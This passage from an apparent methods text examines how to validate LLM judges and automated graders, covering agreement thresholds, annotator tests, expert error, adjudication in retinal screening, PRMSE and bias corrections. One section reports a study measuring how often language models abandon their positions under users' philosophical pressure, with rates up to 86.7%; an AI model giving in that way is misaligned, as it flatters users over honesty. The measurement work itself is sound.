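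At a correlation of 0.70, one set of scores accounts for about half the variation in the other, which makes 0.70 a reasonable minimum, though still a convention. The permitted loss of 0.10 raises the standard on easier tasks. If two human raters agree at 0.85, the machine has to reach 0.75. If they agree at only 0.65, the 0.70 minimum requires the machine to agree with a human better than another human does, and it usually makes sense to improve the scoring instructions or the raters' training first.

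The subgroup rule detects bias that overall figures can hide. Suppose a machine scores native speakers 0.2 standard deviations too high and an equally large group of other test-takers 0.2 too low. The overall averages would still match, and the weighted kappa might fall only slightly. But every comparison between the two groups would be off by 0.4 standard deviations, which could decide who gets a university place.

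### Agreement close to human–human agreement

Many developers of language-model judges compare the judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another, instead of using a fixed threshold. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepSurvey* for a judge that evaluates machine-written surveys of scientific literature. The judge had a kappa of 0.6463 with human experts, which they describe as approaching the human–human figure of 0.6958. If the essay-scoring limits applied here, the judge would be within the permitted loss of 0.10 but below the minimum of 0.70.

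This yardstick is fair only if the judge and the humans are compared in the same way. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, used judges to decide whether equations proposed by language models respected scientific constraints, whether they had the same structure as a hidden law, and whether a model had reproduced a published formula from memory. Five experts labelled 135 items for each judge. The kappas between the judges and the experts' majority were 0.82, 0.84 (quadratically weighted, for the structure scores) and 0.77, each within the range of kappas between pairs of experts.

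These are high kappas, and the experts evidently agreed well too. But agreeing with a majority of five is easier than agreeing with one expert, because the majority makes fewer random mistakes. If each expert were right 85% of the time, any two of them would have a kappa of about 0.49, while an equally accurate judge would have a kappa of about 0.66 with the majority of five. A judge that was right only 76% of the time would reach 0.49 with the majority and appear to match the experts. Being "within the human range" is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, although the kappas are still good evidence for these judges. A fairer comparison would leave out one expert at a time and measure how well that expert and the judge each agree with the other four.

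### When the humans barely agree

*Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether language models abandon a position when a user challenges it with a philosophical argument. The judge, GPT-4o, compared each model's answer under pressure with its original answer and decided whether the model had held its position, partly given in or fully given in. Two people labelled the same 30 items. With partly and fully giving in counted as one category, their kappa with each other was 0.395, and their kappas with the judge were 0.405 and 0.469. On the full set of 152 items, human–judge kappa was 0.514.

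This judge meets the relative standard as clearly as Huang and colleagues' judges do. But with 30 items, the confidence interval for the human–human kappa runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.73, so the level of agreement the judge has to match is uncertain. Even if the figures are exact, a judge that agrees with people as well as they agree with one another is only as reliable as one of those people.

The result supports using the judge in place of one of the two raters, because the labels would probably be about as noisy as before. Noisy labels can still reveal large differences between models if the mistakes don't depend on which model is being graded. The share of answers labelled as capitulation ranged from 23.3% for Nemotron 3 Super to 86.7% for Ministral 8B, and random labelling errors are unlikely to explain that whole difference. A difference of a few percentage points would be much harder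 to trust, as would the label on any single answer.

Au and Noronha suggest that most of the error comes from ambiguous labels, not from a systematic failure of the judge. They may be right, since most disagreements were between neighbouring labels. But similar kappas don't prove this, because a judge that was consistently too strict could produce the same kappa.

The ambiguity also affects their main result. Disagreement was concentrated around partial capitulation, which the headline rate counts as giving in. Only 12.2% of Ministral's answers were full capitulations, so most of its 86.7% rate comes from the label that people found hardest to apply. The researchers would need to define partial capitulation more clearly and then measure again how well people agree when they use it, because a better judge wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

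### The alternative annotator test

A pass mark based on human–human agreement still leaves open how close is close enough, and whether chance could explain the result. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a statistical test that gives a yes or no. It needs at least three raters and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 cases. For categories, it works as follows:

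1. Set one expert aside. On each case, calculate what share of the remaining experts gave the same label as that expert, and what share gave the same label as the judge.
2. Whoever has the higher share wins the case, and a tie counts as a win for both. Subtract the judge's win rate from the expert's.
3. Use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether this difference is below a margin, ε. If it is significantly below ε, the judge beats that expert.
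4. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

The margin accounts for a language model costing less than human raters. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, who cost the most.

With three experts and yes-or-no labels, the calculation is simple. If the judge and the expert who was set aside give the same label, they tie. If they give different labels, one of them wins only when the two remaining experts agree with each other. The test therefore compares how often the set-aside expert's label differs from all the others, including the judge's, with how often the judge's label differs from all three experts' labels.

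Suppose three experts and a judge rate 100 answers, and the judge contradicts all three experts on 10 of them:

| Expert | Answers on which only this expert disagreed | Difference in win rates | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | −0.04 | Judge wins | Judge wins | Judge wins |
| B | 6 | 0.04 | No win | Judge wins | Judge wins |
| C | 1 | 0.09 | No win | No win | Judge wins |
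| **Result** | | | **1 of 3: fails** | **2 of 3: passes** | **3 of 3: passes** |

The ratings are the same in every column, so the margin alone decides the result. The judge is less consistent with the panel than experts B and C, but it still passes at margins of 0.15 and 0.2 because the test counts it as "beating" an expert as long as it is not much worse.

The largest margin, ε = 0.2, can be very lenient. If the three experts agreed with one another on all 100 answers and the judge contradicted them on 13, the judge would still beat every expert. Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring the judge to beat more than half the experts where mistakes have serious consequences, but that wouldn't help here because the judge already beats all three. A hospital would need a smaller margin, even though its raters are experts.

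Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six language models and ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied between questions within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, every model they tested passed on questions about colour, but the models did poorly on questions about asymmetry and irregular borders. A developer whose grader answers several questions should therefore test it on each question separately.

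### A version for changing panels

The test requires knowing who gave each rating, and each rater has to label enough cases for a t-test. Crowdsourced datasets often don't meet those conditions. In a follow-up, *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) offer a version that ignores the raters' identities. Their team includes all three people who developed the original test. They say the original requires the same people to rate every case, which seems too strong, since its formulas allow for missing ratings and Calderon and colleagues used datasets in which each person had rated only some of the items.

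The new version repeatedly resamples the cases. Each time, it draws three human ratings per case, replaces one of them with the judge's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The default limit on the drop in alpha is a tenth of the humans' disagreement, which is 1 minus their alpha. If the humans' alpha is 0.70, the limit is a drop of 0.03, to 0.67. The judge passes if the drop stays below the limit in at least 95% of the resamples.

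This margin shrinks as the experts agree more. If they agreed perfectly, the judge would have to be perfect too. In one dataset of image captions, the human alpha was 0.87, so the permitted loss was only about 0.013. The best judge lowered alpha to 0.85 and failed.

Omar and colleagues simulated raters and judges on cases with known answers. With 100 cases, their test accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the simulated humans and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 200 cases, it accepted 98% of the more accurate judges. At the same false acceptance rate, their test accepted more good judges than the original test.

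A dataset of small photographs with known labels gave similar results. Eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the human raters passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Across all 20 real datasets, judges passed in 35% of judge-dataset pairings with the default prompt and in 47% when each judge used its best prompt.

Low agreement among the human experts makes the original test harder to pass, because the remaining experts are too inconsistent to show whether the judge or the excluded expert fits in better with them. It makes the new test easier, because the permitted loss in alpha grows. For example, if a judge that labels at random replaces one of three ratings, only one pair in three still consists of two humans, so alpha falls to about a third of its former value. If the humans' alpha was 0.30, the loss is 0.20 and the permitted loss is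 0.07, so the judge fails. If their alpha was 0.10, the loss is about 0.07 and the permitted loss is 0.09, so even a random judge can pass.

In the simulations, random judges began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Au and Noronha's two raters, with a kappa of 0.395, would meet that minimum, but the lower end of their confidence interval would not.

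A judge can also pass by agreeing with most of the raters while ignoring the rest. Omar and colleagues simulated a panel in which a large group and a small group held different views. Judges that followed the large group usually passed, even though they didn't represent the small one. If both views matter, the developer can run the test within each group, which requires at least three ratings per case from every group.

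## When the experts are themselves wrong

All the pass marks in the previous section reward a grader for agreeing with the experts, even on cases where the experts are wrong.

### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose half the cases in a set are positive, and an expert correctly classifies 80% of the positives and 80% of the negatives. A perfect grader agrees with this expert whenever the expert is right, which is 80% of the time. A second expert who is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes agrees with the first only 68% of the time, because both are right in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

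A grader that reverses the first expert's answer on a random 5% of cases, and copies it on the rest, agrees with the expert 95% of the time. Since the expert is right on 80% of cases, the grader is right on only 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%.

| | Correct | Agreement with the expert | Kappa with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect grader** | 100% | 80% | 0.60 |
| **Second expert** | 80% | 68% | 0.36 |
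| **Copying grader** | 77% | 95% | 0.90 |

A developer who had only the first expert's labels would choose the copying grader, which is the least accurate of the three. Comparing it with human–human agreement wouldn't help, because both graders exceed 68%.

If an expert is right on 80% of cases, a grader that agrees with the expert on 80% of cases could be anywhere from 60% to 100% accurate. It is 100% accurate if the expert is wrong on every case where they differ, and 60% accurate if the expert is right on all of them. At 95% agreement, the range narrows to between 75% and 85%. Very high agreement therefore shows that a grader is about as accurate as the expert, which is useful if the expert is accurate enough, but it also rules out the grader being much better.

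### Mistakes that experts share

If three experts are each right on 80% of cases and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right on 89.6% of cases (all three are right on 51.2%, and exactly two are right on 38.4%). But if all three give the same wrong answer on the same 20% of cases, the majority is right on only 80%, no better than one expert.

Real panels probably fall in between. Suppose three experts are each still right 80% of the time, but all three are wrong on the same 10% of cases and their other mistakes are unrelated. Their majority is then right 86.9% of the time, and adding more experts of the same kind could never raise that above 90%. A grader that made only the shared mistakes would agree with the majority on 96.9% of cases, while a perfect grader would agree on 86.9%.

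Shared mistakes also make the experts look more accurate. Any two of them now agree on 82% of cases instead of 68%, although neither has improved. Two experts who were each right 90% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would also agree on 82%. All three experts would be unanimous on 73% of cases in both situations, so developers need evidence from outside the panel to tell which situation they are in.

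### Comparing both sides with a third measurement

A third measurement can provide that evidence even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose it is right on 90% of cases, and its mistakes are unrelated to anyone else's. The perfect grader would agree with it on 90% of cases, the second expert on 74% and the copying grader on 72%. These figures understate all three accuracies but rank them correctly.

In *Human Versus Machine*, Jammal, Thompson and colleagues (2020) used this approach to compare the scan-trained glaucoma model with two glaucoma specialists. They drew 490 photographs at random from the model's test set, each of a different eye, from 370 people. The specialists independently scored each photograph from 0 to 10 for the probability of glaucoma damage to the optic nerve, with no other information about the patients. The team averaged the two specialists' scores.

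The reference was repeated visual-field loss. Two reviewers examined five visual-field tests for each eye, looked for a consistent pattern of glaucoma damage, and settled disagreements by consensus. They found this pattern in 210 eyes. The reference therefore still involved human judgement, but of a different test from the one the specialists and the model read.

The team kept structural damage out of its definition of glaucoma because a definition based on the appearance of the optic nerve would have favoured the specialists, who judge photographs by it, and one based on the thickness of the nerve fibre layer would have favoured the model, which estimates that thickness. The composite reference that Mariottoni and colleagues later built would have had the same problem here, because it requires an abnormal scan as well as visual-field loss.

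| | Model | Specialists' average | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Area under the curve** | 0.801 | 0.775 | 0.222 |
| **Partial area, specificity 85–100%** | 0.529 | 0.411 | 0.016 |
| **Correlation with overall visual-field loss** | 0.54 | 0.48 | <0.001 |

The partial area covers only the cut-offs that wrongly flag at most 15% of eyes without visual-field loss. This range matters for screening, where most people don't have glaucoma. The raw area in this range can't exceed 0.15, so the figures are presumably average sensitivities of about 53% for the model and 41% for the specialists.

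Judged against the visual fields, the model appears to have been at least as good as the specialists. A developer who knew only that its predictions had a correlation of 0.65, in absolute value, with the specialists' scores might have concluded that it was a mediocre imitation of them. The paper's abstract says the model performed "as well as, if not better than" the human graders, while its conclusion says the model "outperformed" them. The abstract is closer to the evidence, because the difference in the full area under the curve could easily be due to chance.

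One limit of the comparison is that some eyes with normal visual fields probably had early glaucoma, so a correct warning about them counted as a false alarm. Jammal and colleagues argue that this would affect the model and the specialists alike, but it might not affect them equally. They cite evidence that scans may detect damage five or six years before the first visual-field defect. If the model had learned to recognise more of this early damage than the specialists could, more of its correct warnings than theirs would count as false alarms.

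Other features of the study could have helped or hurt the specialists. The patients came from a specialist hospital, where doctors' opinions of the optic nerve had probably influenced who stayed under observation, and this may have favoured human grading. Averaging two specialists' scores probably helped them too, because one specialist's scores would be noisier. Giving their opinion of a photograph as a probability may have hurt them, because doctors don't usually do this. The study used only two specialists and one hospital's patients, so it can't show how the model would compare with specialists in general. Jammal and colleagues say the model needs testing on data from elsewhere.

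### Correcting for noise in the raters' scores

Often there is no third measurement. If the raters' errors are random, developers can still estimate how much those errors lower a grader's results, but they can't tell which ratings are wrong.

The usual starting point is to treat a rater's score as T + E, where T is the average score that an unlimited number of raters would give the same answer and E is one rater's random error. Test designers call T the *true score*, but it may differ from the ground truth.

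If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two raters equals the share of the variation in one rater's scores that comes from T. This leads to a simple correction:

corrected correlation = (correlation between grader and rater) / √(correlation between two raters)

If a grader correlates at 0.60 with a rater, and two raters correlate at 0.50 with each other, the grader's estimated correlation with T is 0.60 / √0.50 = 0.85. Even a grader that predicted T perfectly could correlate at only √0.50 = 0.71 with a single rater. To apply the correction to the glaucoma specialists, we would need the correlation between them, which the main text of *Human Versus Machine* doesn't include.

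A correlation doesn't reveal whether a grader's scores are all too high, or too spread out. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, recommend a measure that does, the *proportional reduction in mean squared error* (PRMSE):

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared difference between the grader's score and T) / (variance of T)

A value of 1 means that the grader predicts T perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than giving every answer the average score. Nobody can observe T, but two ratings of the same answers are enough to estimate both parts of the fraction:

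- Half the average squared difference between the two raters estimates the variance of one rater's errors.
- Subtracting this error variance from the variance of the raters' scores gives the variance of T.
- Subtracting it from the average squared difference between the grader and a rater gives the average squared difference between the grader and T.

Suppose the raters' scores have a variance of 1.00, the average squared difference between two raters is 0.80, and the average squared difference between the grader and a rater is 0.52. The error variance is then 0.40, the variance of T is 0.60, and the grader's average squared error is 0.12. PRMSE is therefore 1 − 0.12/0.60 = 0.80. Without the correction, it would be 1 − 0.52/1.00 = 0.48. If the grader scored every answer 0.3 points higher, its correlations would stay the same but its PRMSE would fall to 0.65.

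Loukina and colleagues tested PRMSE on 10,000 simulated answers with known true scores. For one simulated grader with a true value of 0.80, the uncorrected figure ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on how consistent the raters were, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82. Comparing the grader with human–human agreement, as the essay-scoring rules do, also gave results that depended on the raters. The same grader's lead over the human raters ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, and when different graders were evaluated against different raters, some nearly perfect graders ranked below mediocre ones.

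Loukina and colleagues recommend estimating PRMSE from at least 1,000 randomly chosen answers with two human scores each, or perhaps 500 if the raters correlate above 0.65. That is far more than the 50 to 100 cases suggested for the alternative annotator test. With 100 such answers and inconsistent raters, some estimates came out at about 1.6, which is impossible for a true value. The method also assumes that a rater's errors average zero and don't depend on the answer. Loukina and colleagues leave open how well it works when some answers are harder to score than others.

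There is also no accepted pass mark. In *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) altered the machine scores for one question in an English test for schoolchildren. Two of the altered sets of scores had almost the same PRMSE, 0.66 and 0.68. But in a shortened version of the test, the first set placed 92.2% of pupils at the same performance level as human scoring did, while the second placed 98.7% at the same level.

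They also mention a question with a weighted kappa of 0.86 but a PRMSE of only 0.25. Rounding is one possible cause. Suppose raters score half the answers 0 and half 1, and a grader gives the first group 0.45 and the second 0.55. The grader's rounded scores agree perfectly with the raters' scores, but its unrounded scores have a PRMSE of 0.19.

*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) uses PRMSE and weighted kappa to evaluate generative-AI graders of school answers. It proposes that a grader's PRMSE should be high and comparable to a second human rater's.

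Both corrections remove only the errors that differ between raters. Suppose every rater gives long essays credit they don't deserve. Averaging more raters doesn't remove this credit, so it becomes part of T. Say the variance is 1 for essay quality, 0.5 for the undeserved credit, and 0.5 for each rater's own errors, all uncorrelated. Two raters would correlate at a respectable 0.75. A grader that measured quality perfectly would have a corrected correlation of 0.82 and a PRMSE of 0.67, while a grader that measured quality perfectly but added the undeserved credit would score 1 on both. Statistical models that use no reference have the same problem unless they make assumptions about the shared errors.

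### Having experts discuss their disagreements

Experts can correct some mistakes by discussing the cases they disagree on, a process called *adjudication*. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) measured its effect on labels for diabetic retinopathy, which damages the blood vessels of the retina. Three retinal specialists graded photographs on a five-level scale, then discussed each photograph they disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

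Of the 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade, the consensus grade was moderate or worse for 210. Each specialist working alone had flagged between 74% and 82% of these. Their majority vote flagged 88.1%, and they found the remaining 25 only through discussion. The weighted kappa between the majority vote and the consensus was very high, at 0.91, even though the vote missed nearly one in eight of these cases.

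Three ophthalmologists from outside the panel each flagged 75% or 76% of the 210, and their majority flagged 83.8%. A retinal specialist looked for the causes of the 193 differences, across all five levels, between this majority and the consensus. The most common cause was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel (36%). Another 20% of the differences involved marks that could be either disease or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. The same dust can appear in many photographs and mislead graders in the same way each time.

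During discussion, the specialists also found that the scale was ambiguous in places, and they settled on more precise definitions than they used in everyday practice. Some of the 25 extra cases may therefore reflect the new definitions rather than earlier mistakes.

The specialists' majority flagged 88.1% of the 210, close to the roughly 87% expected if their misses had been unrelated. This is weak evidence that they shared few mistakes, because the panel discussed only photographs on which its members disagreed. If all three graded a diseased eye as healthy, the reference also recorded it as healthy.

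Krause and colleagues also say that a small set of adjudicated labels substantially improved their grader. They trained it on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades and chose its settings using 3,737 photographs with adjudicated grades. Its area under the curve was 0.986, compared with 0.942 for an earlier model. But the new grader also had more training data, sharper images and a different network design, so the improvement can't be credited to adjudication alone.

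Later tests of Google's retinopathy system also used adjudication. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), which covers 25,326 photographs from Thailand's screening programme, the system detected 97% of cases of moderate or worse retinopathy, with a specificity of 96%. The human graders detected 74%, with a specificity of 98%. A panel adjudicated only the cases where the system and the human grader disagreed, so mistakes they shared counted as correct. Both sets of figures are therefore probably too high, but the comparison between them is more trustworthy because the panel ruled on the disagreements.

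By 2025 the system had screened more than 600,000 people in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked its grades on a random sample of 4,537 photographs, each adjudicated by three ophthalmologists. For severe or worse retinopathy, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The system graded the few cases it missed as moderate, so it still referred those patients to a doctor. However, the sample included only photographs on which the ophthalmologists reached a consensus. Leaving out the most doubtful cases probably made the system look somewhat more accurate.

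Adjudication takes a lot of experts' time, and many studies use less of it. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* used two optometrists as the reference, and a senior specialist decided only the cases on which they disagreed. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* used one ophthalmologist. If that ophthalmologist were as accurate as the first one in Krause's study (75.2% sensitivity and 99.1% specificity), a perfect grader would seem to miss 8% of cases on the same set of photographs, and a quarter of its positive results would count as false alarms.

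Experts can't recover information that the photographs lack, however long they discuss them. For macular swelling, Krause's panel looked for hard exudates near the centre of the macula, and the grader had a sensitivity of 94.9% and a specificity of 94.4% against the panel's consensus. But exudates are a poor sign of swelling, which is why Varadarajan and colleagues took their labels from scans. Krause and colleagues acknowledged the problem and recommended adding scans to the reference. Eight years later, Brant and colleagues still had to rely on exudates because the screening clinics had no scanners.

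## Correcting the grader's scores

Having experts discuss cases improves the labels, but doing this for every case a grader scores is impractical and often unnecessary. A developer who only wants to know what share of an AI system's answers are acceptable can estimate it accurately even if many individual verdicts are wrong, provided the developer knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake.

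### Working back from known error rates

Suppose a language-model judge passes 60% of a system's answers. The developer knows from earlier tests that the judge passes 90% of acceptable answers (its sensitivity) and fails 80% of unacceptable ones (its specificity). If θ is the true share of acceptable answers and p is the share that the judge passes, then

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

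Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is 0.40 / 0.70, or 57%. As a check, 571 of every 1,000 answers would be acceptable, and the judge would pass 514 of them and 86 of the 429 unacceptable ones, for a total of 600 passes.

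Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the uncorrected pass rate is too high when few answers are acceptable and too low when most are. For this judge, it changes from too high to too low when 67% of answers are acceptable. A system with 20% acceptable answers would get a pass rate of 34%, and one with 90% would get 83%, so a true gap of 70 points would appear as 49.

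The formula's denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes acceptable and unacceptable answers at the same rate. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator, so the correction works badly for weak judges.

The correction can also be imprecise even when the judge is decent. Suppose the developer estimated the judge's error rates from 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable answers that people had labelled, and then ran the judge on 10,000 new answers. The standard error of the 57% estimate would be about 0.035, for a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 64%. Having people label 200 random answers from the new system would have given the same standard error, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts would have added no precision.

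Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge helps. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected estimate can beat one based on the human labels alone, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. At 90%, the corrected estimate can do so only when between 17% and 83% of answers are acceptable. They tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and none met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini met it.

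### Why error rates don't transfer

A judge's error rates can differ between systems, so a developer who measures them once and reuses them for every new system can get the wrong estimate. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 on both systems, but its specificity is 0.8 on the old system's answers and only 0.7 on the new system's. If the new system's pass rate is 60%, then 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%, of its answers are acceptable, but a developer using the old specificity would report 57%. The error is larger with a weaker judge. At the same pass rate, if sensitivity is 0.7 and the developer assumes a specificity of 0.6 when it is really 0.5, the estimate is 67% and the true figure is 50%.

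A comparison can even rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose the judge passes 60% of the old system's answers and 62% of the new one's. Correcting both scores with the old error rates gives 57% and 60%, which puts the new system three points ahead. But if the judge's true specificity on the new system's answers is 0.7, the new system's corrected score is 53%, about four points below the old system's.

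There is good reason to expect specificity to change. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used the most accurate model from each provider as a judge and that model's answers as the answer key. When another model made the same mistake as the judge, the judge marked the wrong answer correct. Each judge therefore overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own provider, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones. The paper advises measuring error rates separately for every pair of model and judge.

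Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens if developers skip this step. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. The table shows the estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Maths (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
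|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

(The next part explains the method in the last row.)

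In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from wrong ones. Correcting the scores with shared error rates turned a moderate error into an enormous one, and the confidence interval was far from the true value. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false precision, but the interval was then too wide to be useful.

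The maths result is more worrying because the developer would have had less warning. The judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Using the same error rates for both models looked defensible, but it still produced a confident lead for the wrong one. A developer who wants to compare systems therefore needs human labels for answers from each system, even if a check finds no significant difference in the judge's error rates.

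*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimation, and one version lets them differ between kinds of output. This version should help when the judge is worse on some kinds, such as long answers, but it still needs some information about each kind.

### Prediction-powered inference

If people are going to label some of the new system's answers anyway, there is a simpler correction that doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced under that name in 2023, measures the grader's average error on a trusted sample and adds it back:

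estimate = (grader's mean on all cases) + (mean of human label minus grader's score on the trusted sample)

Suppose the grader scores 10,000 answers and passes 60%. People label a random 200 of the system's answers, which the grader also scores. The people pass 16 answers that the grader fails, and the grader passes 24 that the people fail. The mean difference is (16 − 24) / 200 = −0.04, so the estimated pass rate is 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56. The same calculation works for scores from 1 to 10 or for a thickness in micrometres.

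The standard error has two parts, one from each set of cases. For yes-or-no scores it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / N + (d − b²) / m )

where N is the number of graded cases, m is the size of the trusted sample, d is the share of the sample on which the grader and the people disagree, and b is the mean difference. With 40 disagreements in 200, d is 0.20. The first part is 0.24 / 10,000 = 0.000024, the second is 0.1984 / 200 = 0.00099, and the standard error is 0.032. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels, so grading another 90,000 answers would hardly help.

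The standard error from the human labels alone would be √(0.56 × 0.44 / 200) = 0.035. A grader that disagrees with people on a fifth of cases therefore improves the estimate only slightly, about as much as 40 extra labels would. If it disagreed on 10% of cases, with the same mean difference, the standard error would be 0.023, equivalent to having about 480 labels instead of 200.

A poor grader can make the estimate worse. At 30% disagreement, the standard error would be 0.039, and the developer would do better to ignore the grader. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the grader a weight, λ:

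estimate = (human mean on the trusted sample) + λ × (grader's mean on all cases − grader's mean on the trusted sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best λ depends on how well the grader's scores track the human labels, and software can estimate it from the trusted sample.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods when the developer has a random trusted sample. They proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen. Their formulas give these standard errors for the example, if the grader passes 120 of the 200 sampled answers and people pass 112:

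| Method | 20% disagreement | 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.048 | 0.027 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | 0.028 | 0.022 |

All four give an estimate of 56%, so they differ only in precision. Rogan–Gladen is the least precise with the weaker grader because it divides by J, which is only 0.58 for that grader.

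Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen, because it can stay accurate when the share of acceptable answers in the trusted sample differs from the share in the answers being evaluated. Suppose the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 grades a trusted sample in which 75% of answers are acceptable and an evaluation set in which only 50% are. It passes 72.5% of the trusted sample, 2.5 points below the true share, so prediction-powered inference adds 2.5 points to its pass rate on the evaluation set. That pass rate is 55%, so the corrected estimate is 57.5%, which is 7.5 points too high. Rogan–Gladen gives exactly 50%.

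This advantage depends on sensitivity and specificity staying the same when the mix of answers changes. Fiedler's results show that this assumption can fail badly when the answers come from different systems. It is more plausible when a developer monitors one system over time and its success rate drifts. Even then, the success rate may have fallen because users are asking harder questions, and answers to those could also be harder to judge. If the developer can label a fresh random sample, prediction-powered inference needs fewer assumptions and is more precise.

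The correction doesn't always give a good answer. In the biology comparison, its estimate of Gemma's lead had the right sign but was about three times too large, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value. The method has no systematic error when the labelled questions are a random sample, so Fiedler's labelled questions may have favoured Gemma by chance. The judge's J was only 0.09, so its scores could offset almost none of that imbalance.

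Both corrections treat the human labels as the truth, so any problem with those labels carries over to the corrected scores. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) warn about this in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* for tasks where several ratings are reasonable.

### How many labels a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how far a good judge can reduce the number of labels developers have to pay for. Suppose the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds at its task. Then no unbiased method of combining the judge's verdicts with a random sample of true ones can do better than doubling the number of labels. With 200 labels, the result can be at most as precise as 400 labels would have given without the judge, however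 many answers the judge scores.

The proof has two steps. First, for yes-or-no verdicts, the largest possible saving is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. No unbiased method beats weighted prediction-powered inference, which approaches this figure as the number of graded answers grows. Second, ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge's agreement is no higher than the system's score.

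An example makes the second step easier to understand. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge's verdict is correct on 900 of them. The judge makes 100 mistakes and the system makes 100 mistakes, so there are as many errors in the measurement as there are failures to measure:

| The judge's 100 mistakes | ρ² | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|
| It passes all 100 wrong answers | undefined, since it passes everything | none |
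| It passes 50 wrong answers and fails 50 right ones | 0.20 | 1.25 times the labels |
| It fails 100 right answers and catches every wrong one | 0.44 | 1.8 times the labels |

The judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time in every row, so the agreement rate is a poor guide to how useful the judge will be. It is also a poor guide to bias. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with an agreement rate of r can be biased by as much as 1 − r in either direction, and the direction can differ between systems. At 85% agreement, raw scores are sure to rank two systems correctly only if the systems are more than 30 points apart.

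The limit doesn't apply to the earlier example in which a judge with 10% disagreement made 200 labels worth about 480, because that judge was right on 90% of the answers while the system succeeded on only 56%. Dorner and colleagues give a more general limit that covers such cases. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit is four times the number of labels, and if the judge makes a quarter as many, it is eight times.

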